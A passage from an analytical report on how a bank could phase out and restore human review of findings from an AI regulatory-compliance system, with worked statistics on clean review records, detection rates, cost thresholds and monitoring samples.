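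In the fourth phase, every severe finding gets a review, so the cross-reference rule becomes redundant for flagged gaps. The plan also ends the mandatory review of all Basel III documents, on which the system performs worst, unless the bank keeps that review as a separate rule.

The phases have dates, but Guo and colleagues don't state what error rate would allow the next phase to start, or what result would delay it. The projected savings depend on the later phases, so a manager has a reason to keep to the timetable even if the evidence doesn't yet support moving on.

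A bank could tie the stages to a number of cases instead. For example, an analyst might approve each of the first 100 findings before it takes effect, review the next 400 after they take effect, and then check a weekly sample.

The ComplianceNLP plan has nothing like the middle stage, in which a person still reads everything but no longer holds anything up. A bank could let Minor findings take effect at once and have an analyst read all of them within a week. The bank would keep a full record of errors, and it could still reverse a wrong change to a policy fairly cheaply. This doesn't save much reading time, but it shows what would have happened without prior review. (It would not satisfy the UK standard for decisions about people, because the person has to be able to act before the decision takes effect.)

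The bank could also start with one kind of finding, such as Minor gaps in SEC disclosure rules with no cross-references, and add others as each builds its own record.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose that reviewers check n findings and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest error rate that still gives a clean record at least 5% of the time is the solution of

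(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, this is very close to p = 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A first stage of 100 approvals with no errors therefore shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3%. With 300 cases the limit is 1%, and with 500 it is 0.6%.

Those limits assume that reviewers notice every error. If they catch only a share d of errors, 3 ÷ n is the limit on the rate of caught errors, p × d, and the limit on p rises to 3 ÷ (n × d).

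| Clean reviews | Reviewers catch all errors | They catch half | They catch 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 6% | 9.7% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% | 3.2% |
| 500 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 1.9% |

The last column uses the detection rate for rule-based errors in the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues. The bank's own estimate of d will also be uncertain. If its analysts catch 14 of 20 planted errors, d could be as low as 48%, and a cautious bank would treat 300 clean reviews as support for an error rate of at most about 2%.

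The limit also applies only to the mix of findings in the record. If 11% of 300 findings have three or more cross-references, that group has 33 findings and its limit is about 9%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 clean findings with three or more cross-references, which would take about nine months at the trial's estimated rate of 34 a month. Clustered errors weaken the record further. If the 300 findings came from 30 updates, and the findings from each update were all right or all wrong together, the record would amount to 30 cases and the limit would be about 10%.

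In the fourth month of the ComplianceNLP trial, analysts rejected 7.6% of flagged gaps. At that rate, the chance that they would accept 100 findings in a row is less than one in 2,000. A bank can still estimate an upper limit on the error rate when reviewers find a few errors. The limit is about 1.6% with one error in 300 reviews, 2.1% with two and 3.5% with five.

### How many clean reviews are enough

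The right number depends on the harm an error would do. A review is worth its cost when p × d × L > c, where L is the loss from an escaped error and c is the cost of the review. A clean record puts p × d below 3 ÷ n, so the bank can stop reviewing when

n > 3 × L ÷ c

The formula doesn't depend on the detection rate. Reviewers who miss half of the errors make the record less informative, but they also make further review less valuable, and the two effects cancel. A bank can therefore use the formula to judge when a particular kind of review is no longer worth its cost. The findings could still contain many errors that this kind of review doesn't catch.

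The table uses the invented losses from the earlier cost example and a 47-minute review. The monthly numbers are based on the assumption that the 311 flagged gaps have the same mix of severities as the missed gaps.

| Severity | Assumed loss, in analyst-hours | Clean reviews needed | Findings per month | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 4 | 16 | 93 | 5 days |
| Moderate | 15 | 58 | 126 | 2 weeks |
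| Major | 50 | 192 | 73 | 11 weeks |
| Critical | 400 | 1,532 | 20 | Over 6 years |

Guo and colleagues expect to update the model every six to eight weeks. That is too soon for Critical and Major findings to build up a long enough record, so on these numbers the bank should keep reviewing them, as the fourth phase provides.

The plan to stop reviewing Moderate findings has less support. If analysts rejected 7.6% of them, each review prevented an average loss of 68 minutes and took 47. Reviewing a Minor finding prevented an average loss of only 18 minutes, so the bank could already stop those reviews. If reviews took 15 minutes and caught as many errors, even reviewing Minor findings would save slightly more time than it took.

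Once reviews stop, the bank no longer adds to its record of review results and depends on samples instead. Small samples are slow to reveal a change in the error rate. If an analyst checks ten findings a week and the error rate rises to 5%, the week's sample has a 40% chance of containing at least one error. If the analyst catches only half of the errors, the chance of noticing one is 22%. Every week of delay lets more errors take effect. The bank still needs separate samples of the results that report no gap.

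### When to restore full review

A clean record applies only to the version of the system, the kind of rule and the group of reviewers that produced it, so the bank has reason to start a new record if any of them changes. Before relaxing review, the bank should write down the conditions for relaxing and restoring it. Review should resume automatically when the conditions for restoring it are met, but relaxing it should require a decision from someone who isn't responsible for the project's savings.

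The first condition is a change to the system, such as a new language model, gap threshold or search method, or an update from a supplier. Reviewing the first 100 flagged gaps after each ComplianceNLP update would take the bank about ten days of every six to eight weeks, and about 25 hours of work at 15 minutes per gap. The bank can shorten this period by running the new version on past regulatory updates whose answers it has already settled. Analysts then read the cases where the verdict has changed. The new version must not have been trained on these regulatory updates, or the test will overstate its accuracy.

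The second case is a new type of rule. During the trial, the team took up to about two days to notice and fix the problem with the nested Basel III amendment, while analysts were still reading everything. With less review, findings made during a similar delay could take effect unread, so the bank should hold any from the new type of document until an analyst has checked them. The bank should do the same for a new citation format. If the software doesn't recognize the format, it may count no references, and a review trigger based on the count would stop selecting findings without anyone noticing.

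Analysts may also start to miss more planted errors. Suppose they usually catch 70% and the bank plants 20 a month. They would catch ten or fewer by chance in about 5% of months, so ten is a reasonable alarm level. If their detection rate fell to 50%, the alarm would sound in 59% of months, and at 40% it would sound in 87%.

The bank first has to find out why its reviewers are missing errors, because more review by the same people under the same conditions won't solve this problem. To find out, it may have to give them fewer findings or bring in other readers. It should also discount the recent clean record, because the reviewers who produced it may have been missing errors for some time.

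Errors in the samples are the most direct warning. The ICO suggests returning to manual review when automated decisions fall below the agreed level of accuracy. For low-severity findings, a bank could allow a certain number of ordinary errors per quarter but restore full review at once if a sample contains a Critical gap that the system graded as Minor. The bank would also have to recheck earlier findings, because the error may have begun at any time since the last sample that would have caught it. Rereading one month of Minor and Moderate findings takes about 55 hours at 15 minutes each.

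All of this requires people who can still do the work. Guo and colleagues report that the bank has promised to move analysts to other compliance work rather than cut jobs, so it could call them back. But the analyst budget projected for the last phase would pay for only about 385 of the 615 hours a month needed to read every output. Within that budget, the bank could restore full review of the flagged gaps, but not of the results where the AI found no gap.
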